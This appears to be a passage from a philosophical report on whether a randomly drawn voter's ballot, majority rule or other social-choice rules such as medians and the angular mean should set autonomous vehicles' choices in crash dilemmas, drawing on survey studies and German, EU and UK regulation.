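Other theorists base democracy on equality between citizens and ask for more than equal odds. Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people must be able to see that their society treats them as equals. Having an equal part in making laws can assure them of this, whereas the laws themselves can't, because citizens disagree about whether particular laws serve everyone's interests equally. Anyone who trusts the official can easily see that a draw from the drum treats voters equally. But the people who lose will find it harder to see their equal standing in the result, since the official never had to look at their ballots.

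Christiano defends majority rule but recognises the problem of persistent minorities. A group that loses on issue after issue can cite its losses as public evidence that it is not an equal partner. Saunders and Christiano therefore agree about the fault in majority rule. Lottery voting is one possible remedy, but a society could also devolve power, protect the group's interests by law or require wider agreement.

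In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) defends democracy as part of a society in which nobody ranks above or below anyone else. He holds that such a society requires an equal opportunity to influence political decisions. He denies that the case for democracy is that it gives people what they want or makes them in some sense self-governing. On such a view, what matters is whether the draw puts one citizen above the others, not the minority's 30 per cent chance of getting its way.

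An equal chance of becoming a superior is not enough for social equality, since a country that chose its king by lot would still have a king. But the voter whose ballot is drawn need not resemble a king. If the ballot is secret and the draw happens only once, nobody knows who decided, and that voter can't give further orders, collect favours or otherwise use the power to dominate other people.

That protection disappears if officials follow some of the earlier suggestions for making the drawn voter wiser. If they identify the voter, brief them for weeks and question them about hundreds of cases, then the voter, the officials and anyone else who finds out will know that everyone's rules depend on that person's answers. As the drawn voter becomes better informed, the position becomes more like a public office, and the case for holding the voter accountable grows stronger.

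An equal opportunity to influence decisions may also be the wrong standard. Wodak, in *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, calls it the orthodox view and says an injustice in Australia led him away from it. From 1962 to 1983, enrolling to vote was optional for First Nations citizens but compulsory for other citizens. First Nations citizens had the opportunity to vote, but the law did not treat their participation as equally necessary. The rival view holds that people should have equal influence, not merely an equal opportunity to have it.

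Jakobi (2019), in *The Egalitarian Quality of Lottocracy*, takes the opposite view of assemblies chosen by lot, arguing that an equal chance of selection is as egalitarian as an equally weighted vote. But members of an assembly can argue with each other and compromise, whereas a voter drawn at random decides alone. Someone could therefore accept Jakobi's argument and still think that a lottery that picks one voter gives that person too much power at once.

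Whether the losers must obey a random decision is also an open question. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff defends democracy's authority by appeal to equality. He notes that coin flips and drawing lots also uphold equality, so his argument may extend to them. Estlund would resist this, because he thinks a fair but careless method doesn't give the losers enough reason to comply.

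### Being heard, having influence and being decisive

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "say", which can mean several things. A person is heard if others consider their view before the group decides. A person has influence if their ballot changes the chances of the possible outcomes. A person is decisive if changing their ballot would have changed the outcome.

No voting rule can make people listen, but Saunders argues that the draw gives them more reason to try persuading each other. Raising an option's support from 10 to 20 per cent doubles its chance of being chosen, whereas under majority rule it usually doesn't change the result. However, a majority count records the losing ballots, which can go unread under the draw. An official could count and publish all the ballots before drawing one, though this would also reveal how many people the drawn voter had overruled.

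When 101 voters choose between options A and B, any rule that respects unanimity must raise A's chance of winning from zero to one as its support rises from zero to 101 ballots. Majority rule raises it all at once, at the 51st ballot, while random dictatorship raises it by 1/101 with each ballot. Random dictatorship is the only such rule that gives a ballot the same influence however the others vote, because 101 equal steps from zero to one must each be 1/101. This is the best reason for making the chances proportional to support.

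The next table gives one voter's chance of being decisive. The figures were calculated for this report and do not come from Saunders or the other sources. Under majority rule, a voter is decisive only if the other 100 split 50–50, so the chance of being decisive is the chance of that split.

| How the other 100 people vote | Chance of being decisive under majority rule | Chance of being the drawn voter |
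|---|---|---|
| Each is equally likely to favour either side | 0.080 | 0.0099 |
| Every split from 100–0 to 0–100 is equally likely | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Each favours one given side with probability 0.3 | 0.000013 | 0.0099 |

When opinion is evenly balanced, a voter is about eight times as likely to be decisive under majority rule as under the draw. When opinion leans 70 to 30, a voter is about 760 times as likely to be decisive under the draw. If someone has no idea how the others will split, so that every division is equally likely, the two rules give exactly the same chance. The draw therefore moves power from close contests to lopsided ones without giving people more of it overall.

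A decisive voter also has less power under majority rule than under random dictatorship. If A wins by 51 ballots to 50, each of its 51 supporters is decisive, because any of them could have changed the result by switching, but none could have won without the other 50. Under random dictatorship, the voter who is drawn needs no allies. Whether people find this attractive or alarming depends on whether they imagine themselves or someone else being drawn.

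### What permanent minorities lack

Under majority rule, voters on both sides have the same chance of casting the deciding vote, 0.000013 or about one in 77,000, so the last row of the table does not prove that the minority has unequal power. The sides differ in how likely they are to win. If each of the 101 voters favours the smaller side with probability 0.3, majority rule gives that side about one chance in 77,000 of winning and makes the other side nearly certain to win.

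Members of a secure majority therefore get their way without much individual influence. They usually don't mind, because enough other people want the same thing. A permanent minority must lack something more than an equal chance of being decisive, since in this calculation majority rule gives its members the same chance as everyone else.

Saunders illustrates the problem with an example of nine voters, five of whom always vote together. The other four may get what they want when the five happen to agree with them, but their votes never affect the result. Power is unequal in this example because any of the five, but none of the four, could change a 5–4 result by switching sides. With fixed groups of 71 and 30, nobody could change the result alone, but the 30 can still complain that even if they all voted on every issue, it would never matter.

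The draw answers the complaint about exclusion as a group. Together, the 30 have a 29.7 per cent chance of prevailing, and nobody can take it away by winning a few more votes elsewhere. That chance also gives them bargaining power. A majority facing a 30 per cent chance of total defeat might offer concessions that it would have no need to offer if it were certain to win, provided the two sides can make a binding agreement.

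Losing one vote does not make a group a permanent minority, though. People who lose on one subject may win on many others, and then majority rule may well treat them fairly over time. Amar likewise allowed that majority rule is especially appealing as a fair and democratic method where true pluralism prevails. He also warned against looking for permanent minorities only among ethnic or other demographic groups, since American electoral rules had systematically denied libertarians and socialists fair representation. For a single momentous decision, then, we would need to know how the minority fares on other issues. If its members usually lose, the case for giving them a chance of deciding is much stronger than the 70–30 split alone would make it.

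Taking turns would guarantee such a group some victories, which the draw does not. Saunders considers turn-taking impractical when groups change from issue to issue, and expects that each side would scheme to get its turn on important issues. He argues instead that a minority that has lost every draw so far still has a real chance in the next one, but this is little comfort to the losers when there is only one draw.

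### Which kinds of fairness the draw provides

Expected proportional voice is fair if fairness means impartiality between voters. It also satisfies Broome's principle, provided that citizens have equal claims to decide and there is no more meaningful way to share the decision. That condition is most plausible where a lasting minority faces a lasting majority over something they can't split. Unlike majority rule, expected proportional voice also meets the demand that a person's influence should not depend on how many others agree with them.

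Expected proportional voice fails a standard of equal prospects, because members of the minority are less likely to get their way than members of the majority. People who hold that standard should prefer a coin toss, but they must then explain why one person's wishes should have the same chance as those of 99. It also fails any standard that requires the result of a single decision to be proportional, though majority rule fails that too when there are only two options.

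Theories that require a share in ruling are harder to satisfy, because every ballot but one ends up having no effect on the outcome. Someone who thinks that equal citizens must decide together will regard random dictatorship as a fair way of choosing who rules, but not as a way of ruling together. Saunders's definition of political equality avoids the objection by accepting an equal chance of influence in place of equal influence, but the two sides disagree about whether that substitution is acceptable.

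I think defenders of random dictatorship have the stronger argument when the minority would otherwise have no influence, since a vote that can never affect the outcome isn't much of a share in ruling either. But where majorities shift and votes sometimes affect the outcome, a citizen who trades an equal vote for an equal chance of being drawn gives up a real share in ruling.

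## What a random draw would decide for autonomous vehicles

A government using random dictatorship for autonomous vehicles would first have to decide what each draw would determine. A single draw could set the rule for every vehicle, each vehicle could get its own ballot, or a vehicle could draw a new ballot each time it faced a dilemma. Under all three designs, a 30 per cent minority would decide 30 per cent of cases on average, but it would be likely to get about that share only with many draws, and identical accidents would then end in different ways. Existing law already rules out many of the preferences people might write on a ballot.

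### One draw for every vehicle

Feffer and colleagues had this design in mind. Everyone who uses the roads bears the risk, including people who never ride in an autonomous vehicle. If a 30 per cent minority wants a rule, there is a 70 per cent chance that no vehicle will follow it.

Manufacturers could reverse the result of a draw with a software update, so the obstacles to changing it are political. If the losers could demand another draw whenever they disliked the outcome, the draw would not settle the matter. If only the winners could call one, they never would. The government would therefore have to fix a term in advance. Even if it held a new draw every five years, there would be only ten draws in fifty years.

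A single draw is momentous because lives are at stake, it affects many people, and it settles several questions at once. The same ballot decides how much the number of people saved should matter and whether a vehicle may swerve into a bystander. The government could hold a separate draw for each question, but the answers might conflict. If one drawn voter wants vehicles to save the greater number and another wants them never to swerve, someone has to decide which instruction takes priority.

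The drawn voter might also have answered the wrong question. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) objects to taking what an individual driver should do and making it the rule for all autonomous vehicles. Suppose a vehicle must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. In a single accident, hitting the rider with the helmet may seem the lesser evil because that rider is more likely to survive, but a rule requiring every vehicle to do so would direct crashes at people who take precautions. Ballots for a single draw should therefore ask voters about policies, not isolated accidents.

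### One draw for each vehicle

The manufacturer could instead give each new vehicle its own permanent, randomly drawn ballot. In a large fleet, about 30 per cent of vehicles would follow the minority's rule. Each ballot would govern only one vehicle, so no draw would affect enough people to be momentous for that reason. A regulator could replace a bad ballot by recalling one car.

Pedestrians would meet many vehicles, so their risks would average out, but a private car owner's would not. An owner whose car sacrifices its passengers to save others would bear that risk on every trip, while a neighbour with an identical model might bear none of it.

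Owners would therefore want to know which ballot their car had. If they could find out, they could sell a car with an unwelcome ballot and buy another, and cars that would sacrifice their occupants would end up scrapped. The fleet would gradually come to reflect owners' preferences more than voters'. Keeping the ballots secret would prevent this, but it would mean selling people cars without telling them when those cars would let them die. Robotaxis largely avoid the problem because passengers ride in a different vehicle each time.

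### A fresh draw for each dilemma

A vehicle could also carry many ballots and pick one at random when it could not avoid harming someone. Each draw uses only one voter's model, so the calculation is no harder than with a single average.

Each dilemma gets a new ballot, so the risk and the result of a draw fall only on the people in that accident, although nothing can reverse a death. A single draw is momentous only because of its stakes. The decision to program every vehicle to draw ballots would still affect everyone, and a legislature would have to make it in the usual way.

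### What repetition changes

The standard deviation measures how far results typically fall from their average. If a minority makes up 30 per cent of voters, the share of *n* independent draws that it wins has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7/*n*). The figures below were calculated from this formula, not taken from a published source.

| Number of draws | Standard deviation of the minority's share | Range that contains about 95% of results |
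|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 percentage points | Either 0% or 100% |
| 100 | 4.6 percentage points | 21% to 39% |
| 10,000 | 0.46 percentage points | 29.1% to 30.9% |

The minority's expected share is 30 per cent in every row. A single draw gives it everything or nothing, but over 10,000 draws its actual share will almost certainly be very close to 30 per cent. Amar's plan for a legislature similarly relied on many districts to even out the luck.

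How much the minority's share of contested cases could vary by chance depends on the number of draws that decide those cases. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles could carry almost exactly the right mix of ballots, but if only 100 of them ever faced a dilemma on which the groups disagreed, the minority's share of those cases would still have a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. At ten such cases a year, reaching 100 would take a decade. Since few vehicles would face more than one, drawing a ballot for each vehicle would give the minority nearly the same range of results as drawing one for each dilemma.

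The table also treats every case as equally important. If one case out of 100 matters as much as the other 99 together, the standard deviation weighted by importance rises from 4.6 to about 23 points, because half of what the minority cares about depends on one draw. Repetition therefore works best when there are many cases and none dominates.

### The price of repeated draws

Suppose a vehicle is heading towards a child and can avoid her only by swerving into a 70-year-old man. Seventy per cent of voters want it to swerve, because the child has more life ahead of her, and 30 per cent want it to stay on course regardless of age. Under majority rule, the man always dies. If a voter were drawn at random to decide each case, ten such accidents would kill about seven older people and three children.

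The bereaved families could reasonably ask why identical cases ended differently. A defender of the draw can answer that each case went through the same procedure with the same odds. This is a reasonable answer if the odds are fair, but they depend on the number of voters on each side. If the child and the man have equal claims to life, Broome's principle supports giving each a 50 per cent chance. Drawing a ballot gives the man a 30 per cent chance, which may be fair to the voters but isn't the equal chance that the two people in the road could claim.

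A single draw avoids this inconsistency because every vehicle then handles the same situation in the same way, but the minority's view governs either every case or none. If two groups disagree about one kind of accident and each is to win some of the cases, vehicles must handle some identical accidents differently. The only way to give both groups some wins and stay consistent is to divide the kinds of accident between them, which requires a different sort of voting rule.

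Repeated draws also make vehicles harder to predict. After a single draw, the government can publish the rule and pedestrians can learn it. If every vehicle has its own ballot, a pedestrian would have to know which vehicle was coming to predict what it would do, and with fresh draws even the manufacturer couldn't predict this. The unpredictability would matter less to pedestrians, because it would arise only in emergencies, when few people have time to consider which rule a vehicle follows. It would matter more to the engineers and regulators who have to test every ballot a vehicle might follow, and to courts that must decide whether a death came from a legitimate draw or a fault.

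Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) argue in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* that machines are better suited to random decisions than people are. A person who tosses a coin in private can cheat, whereas a machine can randomise immediately and leave a record for outsiders to check. A reliable record could help the courts by showing that the vehicle had followed the draw properly, though the victim's family might still object to the use of a draw.

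### Would people accept vehicles that choose at random?

Bodenschatz and colleagues also tested whether people want machines to randomise. In a laboratory at a German university, students earned an average of €8.70 for a tedious task. A decider then either chose whether one member of their group or two others would lose their pay, or let the computer choose with equal odds. The losses were imaginary in one condition and real in the other. The researchers later surveyed Americans online about two life-and-death scenarios.

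| Situation | People deciding | Chose the random draw |
|---|---|---|
| One person or two lose their pay, imaginary losses | 52 | 34.6% |
| One person or two lose their pay, real losses | 50 | 46.0% |
| A self-driving car kills one pedestrian or two | 389 | 30.6% |
| An algorithm lets one of two patients die | 372 | 51.1% |

In the first three situations, those who randomised gave up a sure way to harm fewer people. In the hospital scenario, it was unclear which choice would do more good, because one patient was 50 and had a 75 per cent chance of surviving with treatment, while the other was 59 and had an 85 per cent chance. Randomising was more popular in this scenario.

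Bodenschatz and colleagues suggest that real consequences make random choice more attractive. But with only about 50 people in each condition, the difference between 34.6 and 46 per cent could easily be chance. They have better evidence that people were not simply avoiding responsibility. Deciders knew they would learn who had lost money, so randomising would not have kept them from finding out. When 72 other students divided 100 points among the three choices according to how moral they were, randomising received 45.1 points on average and harming one person received 43.6.

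In the survey, 67.6 per cent of respondents wanted the self-driving car to kill one pedestrian, 30.6 per cent wanted a random choice and 1.8 per cent wanted it to kill two. By our own calculation from these published percentages, a car that drew one of these ballots in each such accident would kill two people about 17 per cent of the time (1.8 per cent from the last group plus half of the 30.6 per cent). That averages 1.17 deaths per accident, compared with 1 under majority rule and 1.5 if the car always tossed a coin. Giving the minority its share would therefore lead to about one more death in every six such accidents than majority rule.

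People who support random choice may just want the vehicle to ignore who the victims are. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a vehicle can disregard age and gender without using chance, such as by always staying on course or by alternating between staying and swerving. They asked 102 people about nine dilemmas, each with two options that named a victim and one impartial option. Participants picked the impartial option 76 per cent of the time when it was staying on course, 67 per cent when it was choosing at random and 61 per cent when it was alternating.

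The kind of victim affected participants' choices more than which impartial rule they were offered. Participants chose impartiality in about 90 per cent of dilemmas between a man and a woman, but in only 41 per cent of those between a child and an elderly person. Paulo and colleagues contrast this with earlier research by Bigman and Gray, in which 77.3 per cent of people in one study and 61.1 per cent in another wanted vehicles to treat young and old "equally". Bigman and Gray's question didn't specify what equal treatment would involve. People may support equality in general more than they support any specific rule for achieving it.

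As in most of the earlier coin-toss experiments, none of the participants in either project had to accept a randomly drawn voter's decision. The results still help show which options a ballot should offer. The Moral Machine made visitors choose a victim, so someone who wanted vehicles to ignore personal characteristics had no direct way to say so. A government that drew one of those answers could enforce a preference that the drawn voter did not have.

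### Letting passengers choose

A society could let each passenger set the ethics of the vehicle they ride in, instead of drawing a voter at random. Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed this in *The Ethical Knob* (2017). Their imaginary dial runs from protecting other people, through impartiality, to protecting the passenger. The dial would leave the choice with someone who is present and whom others could perhaps hold responsible.

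Pedestrians would have no say. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this a problem of standing, meaning whose views count. He notes that a vehicle that learns its values from its occupants denies standing to everyone else. His main example is speed, since driving faster benefits the people inside while the extra pollution harms those outside. One study he cites found that programming alone could change an autonomous vehicle's energy efficiency per mile by 13 per cent.

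For a pedestrian, personal settings would work rather like a biased random dictatorship. Each vehicle the pedestrian meets follows one person's preferences, and the pedestrian has no control over whose. The draw includes only people who ride in vehicles, whereas random dictatorship would at least include the pedestrian. It also favours people who travel more, since someone who travels ten times as far as another passenger has about ten times the chance of having their settings apply.

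Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that personal settings would also be bad for the people who chose them. Suppose that each dilemma sets one passenger against two pedestrians, and that you are equally likely to be any of the three. If all vehicles protect their passengers, you have a two-thirds chance of dying in such an accident. If all vehicles save the greater number, your chance is one third. Yet your own setting matters only when you are the passenger, and then you survive only if it protects passengers. Everyone therefore has a reason to choose that setting, but if they all do, they all face the higher risk. Gogoll and Müller favoured one mandatory setting for this reason.

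Survey evidence suggests that people do feel this temptation. In six online studies reprinted in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, participants approved of vehicles that would sacrifice their passengers for others. But most people prefer to buy a vehicle that puts its occupants' safety first, according to *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* also found that people's preferred action depended strongly on whether they took the perspective of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer.

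A vote has a related problem, since people who mostly drive may vote to protect passengers. If 80 per cent of voters mostly drove, 20 per cent mostly walked, and each group voted to protect itself, the walkers would have a 20 per cent chance of deciding the outcome under random dictatorship and no chance under majority rule.

### What the law already decides

Germany went furthest in answering the Moral Machine's questions. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The ninth prohibits distinguishing between victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and forbids offsetting victims against one another, although it allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* notes that the rule also opposes sacrificing pedestrians to save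 a vehicle's occupants. In another rule, the commission concluded that engineers cannot standardise a true choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question.

The German parliament turned part of this into law in 2021. Vehicles with autonomous driving functions must give the highest priority to protecting human life, and when they cannot avoid putting one person or another at risk, their systems may not weigh the people by personal characteristics. The European Commission included a similar ban in its 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, and also prohibited these vehicles from putting the lives of people inside them above those of people outside.

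These laws would remove much of what random dictatorship was supposed to decide. The Moral Machine repeated six comparisons in every session, and four of them concerned age, gender, fitness or social value. A drawn voter could not impose a preference on any of those four. The law also puts people before pets, so the only one of the six left to the voter is the number of victims. The voter could also still decide whether vehicles should swerve and perhaps whether it matters that a pedestrian crossed illegally.

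Britain sets general standards of driving for automated vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport authorises vehicles and must issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026) sets out the ten draft principles that the government published in June 2026. Under these, vehicles should minimise risk to occupants and other road users, and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

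That wording would probably exclude a ballot that made older pedestrians more likely to die, though it does not specify how large an increase in risk is disproportionate. Under another draft principle, vehicles should behave in ways that other road users understand, which counts against giving each vehicle its own ethics. The government decided against a separate principle on explainability, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*.

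The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) made clear that anyone could comment on the draft, with or without technical knowledge. But ministers may give each comment as much or as little weight as they like, which they could not do with votes. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026), by the British technology trade association techUK, reports that the department still has to analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect.

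In September 2026, the US Department of Transportation released a non-binding national strategy in which it promised further rules, including a first step towards performance standards for automated driving. The same month, California enacted Senate Bill 1246, most of which applies from July 2028. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) describes requirements for remote operators, incident reports and vehicles that obstruct emergency crews, but none for how a vehicle should choose between victims.

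Legislators and ministers therefore set the limits, and manufacturers settle the rest when they write and train the software. This matters for the objection that random dictatorship lets one stranger decide for everyone. Where the law sets no rule, the decision is already often made by a company's engineers, whom nobody elected or drew by lot. Unlike a randomly drawn voter, they are experts and their employer can be sued, but members of the public do not have an equal chance of being in their position.

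### Whether to vote at all

The philosopher John Harris thinks it is a mistake to consult the public in this way. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), he argues that people's preference for an outcome does not make it permissible to program vehicles to produce it. If it is wrong to condemn a pedestrian for being old, it is still wrong after a million people approve. His objection applies to majority rule and preference averaging as much as to random dictatorship.

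One reply is that people who disagree about a moral question may still need a common rule, and voting can be a fair way to get one even if the result isn't evidence of what is right. This works only for questions that a community is entitled to settle. Even a fair vote could not justify killing a patient for their organs. Harris's argument is therefore a good reason to keep some options off the ballot, as German law does, but it leaves open how to choose among the rest. He allows in a note that a coin toss can at least produce a result when there is no reason to prefer one outcome, which supports leaving such choices to chance without any voters.

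Another critic, Hubert Etienne, objects to the quality of the votes. In a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he argues that the Moral Machine's participants were disproportionately tech-savvy and gave immediate reactions instead of reasoning about what was right. He says that adding up uninformed beliefs does not produce reasoned knowledge.

Drawing a voter from the electoral roll and briefing that person would answer much of this, but nobody could brief a new voter during each emergency. The government could instead draw 1,000 voters in advance, brief them all and load their ballots into every vehicle for later draws. If 30 per cent of the electorate held a minority view, that view's share of the ballots would have a standard deviation of only 1.4 percentage points. But the 1,000 briefed voters could also discuss the question and vote on it, so the government would have to explain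 why it was drawing from their ballots instead of letting them decide together.

Baum argues more generally that society has no single ethical view for a machine to discover, because the result depends on how its designers, who must first choose whose views count, measure those views and combine them. Random dictatorship only specifies how to combine them.

Children are an example of why the first choice matters. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and children have a great deal at stake in how vehicles treat pedestrians. Under random dictatorship, a group without ballots has no chance of deciding. Parents could cast a ballot for each of their children, but they would then have a greater chance of deciding than other adults, and they may be wrong about what is good for their children.

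A person's values are difficult to measure because people are inconsistent. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A vehicle programmed to copy her driving would speed, while one programmed to follow her stated opinions would save energy. If she were the drawn voter, the choice of method could determine how every vehicle drives. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, in which annual rates ranged from −6 per cent to infinity, partly because the researchers used different methods.

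Some people have no preference to measure. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* surveyed 406 people, who could decline to say whether a car should swerve and endanger its passengers to spare pedestrians. They declined in 18.9 per cent of cases. If an official drew a blank ballot, the government could draw again, which would give undecided people no influence, or it could follow a default such as staying on course, which would count their indecision as support for that default.

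Baum's argument undermines the claim that drawing a ballot frees engineers from ethical choices, but it gives no reason to trust the engineers' own choices more. He does not conclude that experts should choose instead, and he points out that designers who reject voting still have to decide whose interests count, including those of future generations.

### Accidents and ordinary driving

Many critics think life-and-death dilemmas have little to do with driving. Real vehicles rarely face exactly two outcomes, they cannot predict with certainty who will die, and a good engineer tries to prevent the situation from arising. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) warns that misusing such dilemmas in machine ethics could have catastrophic consequences, although it accepts that they have some proper uses. Philosophers also disagree about whether it helps to compare crashes with the trolley problem,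 the thought experiment behind the Moral Machine (Nyholm 2023, *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*).

In an early reply, *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) argued that automated vehicles will occasionally crash even if every sensor and program works perfectly, and that some of their decisions just before a crash will have a moral component. This shows that the problem exists, but not that it is common or resembles the questions in a survey. In interviews for *All things equal*, some experts on autonomous vehicles preferred to hit one person instead of a group partly because a group's movements are harder to predict. They treated uncertainty as part of the moral choice, whereas the Moral Machine had removed it.

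The stronger reply is Zhang and Conitzer's point that vehicles also trade one person's risk against another's in ordinary driving. A car that leaves more room for a cyclist may move closer to oncoming traffic, and one that slows down near parked cars protects children who might run out but delays everyone behind it. Over millions of journeys, these small differences could affect more people than all the true dilemmas combined. These everyday choices raise the same question of whose preferences should count.

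Random dictatorship is a poor way to answer that question for ordinary driving because a compromise is usually available, which is not the case when a vehicle must hit one person or another. Suppose that a third of voters want cars to leave cyclists 1 metre of room, a third want 1.5 metres and a third want 2 metres. A single draw that applies to all vehicles has a two-thirds chance of choosing an extreme. With a fresh draw each time a car overtakes, a cyclist could get 1 metre from one car and 2 from the next, and would have to ride as if every car might pass at 1 metre. Choosing the median would set the distance at 1.5 metres. As with random dictatorship, nobody could gain by misreporting their preference, provided each voter prefers distances closer to their own favourite.

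## Voting rules that replace the single drawn ballot

Gibbard's theorem means that, with three or more options, any replacement for random dictatorship must give up at least one of its virtues, unless voters' preferences have some special structure. The alternatives below either give up a virtue or rely on such a structure, but they remove some of the draw's faults.

Two simple cases help to compare the voting rules. In the 70–30 case, 70 voters want X and 30 want Y. In the compromise case, 40 voters rank A first, 40 rank C first and 20 rank B first. The A and C voters all rank B second, and the B voters split evenly between A and C as their second choice.

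### Medians

Choosing the median works well for deciding how much room a car should leave a cyclist because the answers lie along a line. If the median is 1.5 metres, someone who wants 1 metre can't lower it by reporting half a metre, and reporting more than 1.5 metres could only raise it.

The median can be extended to a preference vector, which contains many weights, in two common ways. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle weight for each feature separately. The geometric median treats each voter's vector as a point and picks the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Citing earlier work, Feffer and colleagues note that an individual can't gain by lying under the coordinate-wise median, although a group acting together sometimes can. An individual can sometimes gain by lying under the geometric median.

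In the model with two uniform groups, suppose that 70 of 100 voters share one vector and 30 share another. When the 100 weights for any feature are listed in order, the middle two both belong to the majority. The coordinate-wise median is therefore the majority's vector, and the majority wins every contested case. The geometric median gives the same result, because moving any distance from the majority's vector puts 70 voters that much farther away and brings the other 30 closer by at most the same amount, so the total distance increases. Medians resist exaggeration because they don't depend on how far away the outlying voters are, and in this model the whole minority is outlying.

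The coordinate-wise median can also produce weights that suit nobody. Suppose one voter cares only about deaths, another only about injuries and a third only about obeying traffic law. On each feature, two of the three weights are zero, so the median is zero. The vehicle would be indifferent between all outcomes, even when one was better in all three respects and so every voter preferred it.

### Exchange rates that don't multiply

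Medians cause a different problem when voters compare several harms in pairs. Conitzer and colleagues illustrated it in their 2015 paper with three voters who set exchange rates between clearing forest, using gasoline and producing trash.

| | Gallons of gasoline as bad as an acre of forest | Bags of trash as bad as a gallon of gasoline | Bags of trash as bad as an acre of forest |
|---|---|---|---|
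| Voter 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Voter 2 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Voter 3 | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Median | 200 | 2 | 300 |

Each voter is consistent. Voter 1, for example, thinks an acre is as bad as 100 gallons and a gallon as bad as 2 bags, which makes an acre as bad as 200 bags. The medians are inconsistent, because 200 gallons per acre times 2 bags per gallon is 400 bags per acre, not 300. This can happen because a different voter supplies the median in each column. A government using these rates would value an acre at 300 bags if it compared forest with trash directly, and at 400 if it converted forest to gasoline and then gasoline to trash.

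*Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs* (Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) proposes choosing the consistent set of rates that departs least from the votes. The simplest version minimizes the sum of the differences between the chosen rates and every voter's rates. In the example, it keeps the medians of 200 and 300 and lowers the rate between gasoline and trash to 1.5, because a change of 0.5 adds much less to the total than a change of 50 or 100.

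However, the size of the numbers depends on the units. If voters measured forest in units 10,000 times smaller, this version would put the rate between gasoline and trash back to 2, even though no voter had changed their mind about either. Using logarithms to measure disagreement by ratios removes this dependence, because the gap between 100 and 200 then counts the same as the gap between 1 and 2. Conitzer and colleagues proved that this logarithmic rule is the only one of its kind that is independent of units, in a strong sense they define, and always picks the median when there are only two activities.

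The logarithmic rule doesn't always give a single answer. In the three-voter example, a separate calculation gives a tie between lowering the first median to 150, lowering the second to 1.5 and raising the third to 400, so the rule would need a tie-breaker.

An autonomous vehicle needs exchange rates of this kind, for instance between minutes of delay and a small risk of injury. The logarithmic rule would produce consistent rates that do not depend on any single person. It would not help a permanent minority, because a majority that agrees on every rate also determines every median. Conitzer and colleagues left open whether voters could gain by misreporting their rates.

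### A different average

Repeated draws can give a minority its share of contested cases, but vehicles then treat identical accidents differently. A recent proposal avoids this inconsistency by averaging the voters' vectors differently. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) studies the angular mean, the direction that minimises the sum of the squared angles to all of those vectors.

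With two groups, the angular mean divides the angle between their vectors in proportion to the groups' sizes. If the minority has 30 per cent of the voters and the groups are 90 degrees apart, the mean lies 27 degrees from the majority's vector. In Feffer and colleagues' model, the minority's share of contested cases is this angle divided by the angle between the groups, so the minority wins 27/90, or exactly 30 per cent. It wins the same share at every angle below 180 degrees, whereas ordinary averaging always gives it less.

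The minority still wins the cases it cares about most, relative to the majority. With ordinary averaging, its margin has to be about 2.3 times the majority's to win. With the angular mean, it has to be about 2.0 times when the groups are 90 degrees apart and 1.4 times when they are 150 degrees apart. Every vehicle can follow the same published weights, without anyone drawing a ballot.

Baharav and colleagues proved that if cases are evenly spread in all directions, the angular mean agrees with each group, however many there are, on a share of comparisons at least as large as the group's share of the population. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it counts comparisons on which everyone agrees. For a minority of 30 per cent, any weights within 126 degrees of its vector would satisfy it. If the two groups were 120 degrees apart, a society could adopt the majority's vector, let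 the minority lose every contested case, and still satisfy the guarantee. With two groups, the angular mean does much better than the guarantee requires, but this doesn't show that it would with many groups.

The angular mean also gives voters no incentive to report honestly. When the groups are 90 degrees apart and the minority is honest, the majority can report a vector rotated about 39 degrees from its true one, away from the minority's. The mean then points exactly where the majority wants.

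In practice, the choice of average may matter little. Baharav and colleagues compared five rules on 137 preference vectors from the Moral Machine data. The vectors were only 21 degrees apart on average, and the angular mean and the ordinary average differed by 0.03 degrees. To create stronger disagreement, the researchers kept only the two features on which the vectors diverged most. The table uses figures converted from their published scores to show how often each rule agreed with the voter it served worst.

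| Rule | All features | Two most divisive features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 81% | 0.3% |
| Geometric median | 81% | 0.7% |
| Angular mean | 81% | 1.4% |
| Borda count | 81% | 3.3% |
| Proportional Sequential Borda | 81% | 22% |

The angular mean did better than the ordinary average on the divisive features, but two rules that hold a new vote on each set of options did better still. Proportional Sequential Borda, which Patrick Lederer introduced in 2025, ranks options one place at a time and reduces the weight of voters who have already influenced the ranking. It ranked ten options in these tests, but a vehicle facing two possible outcomes has only one comparison to make, so the rule has no later choices in which to give other voters more influence.

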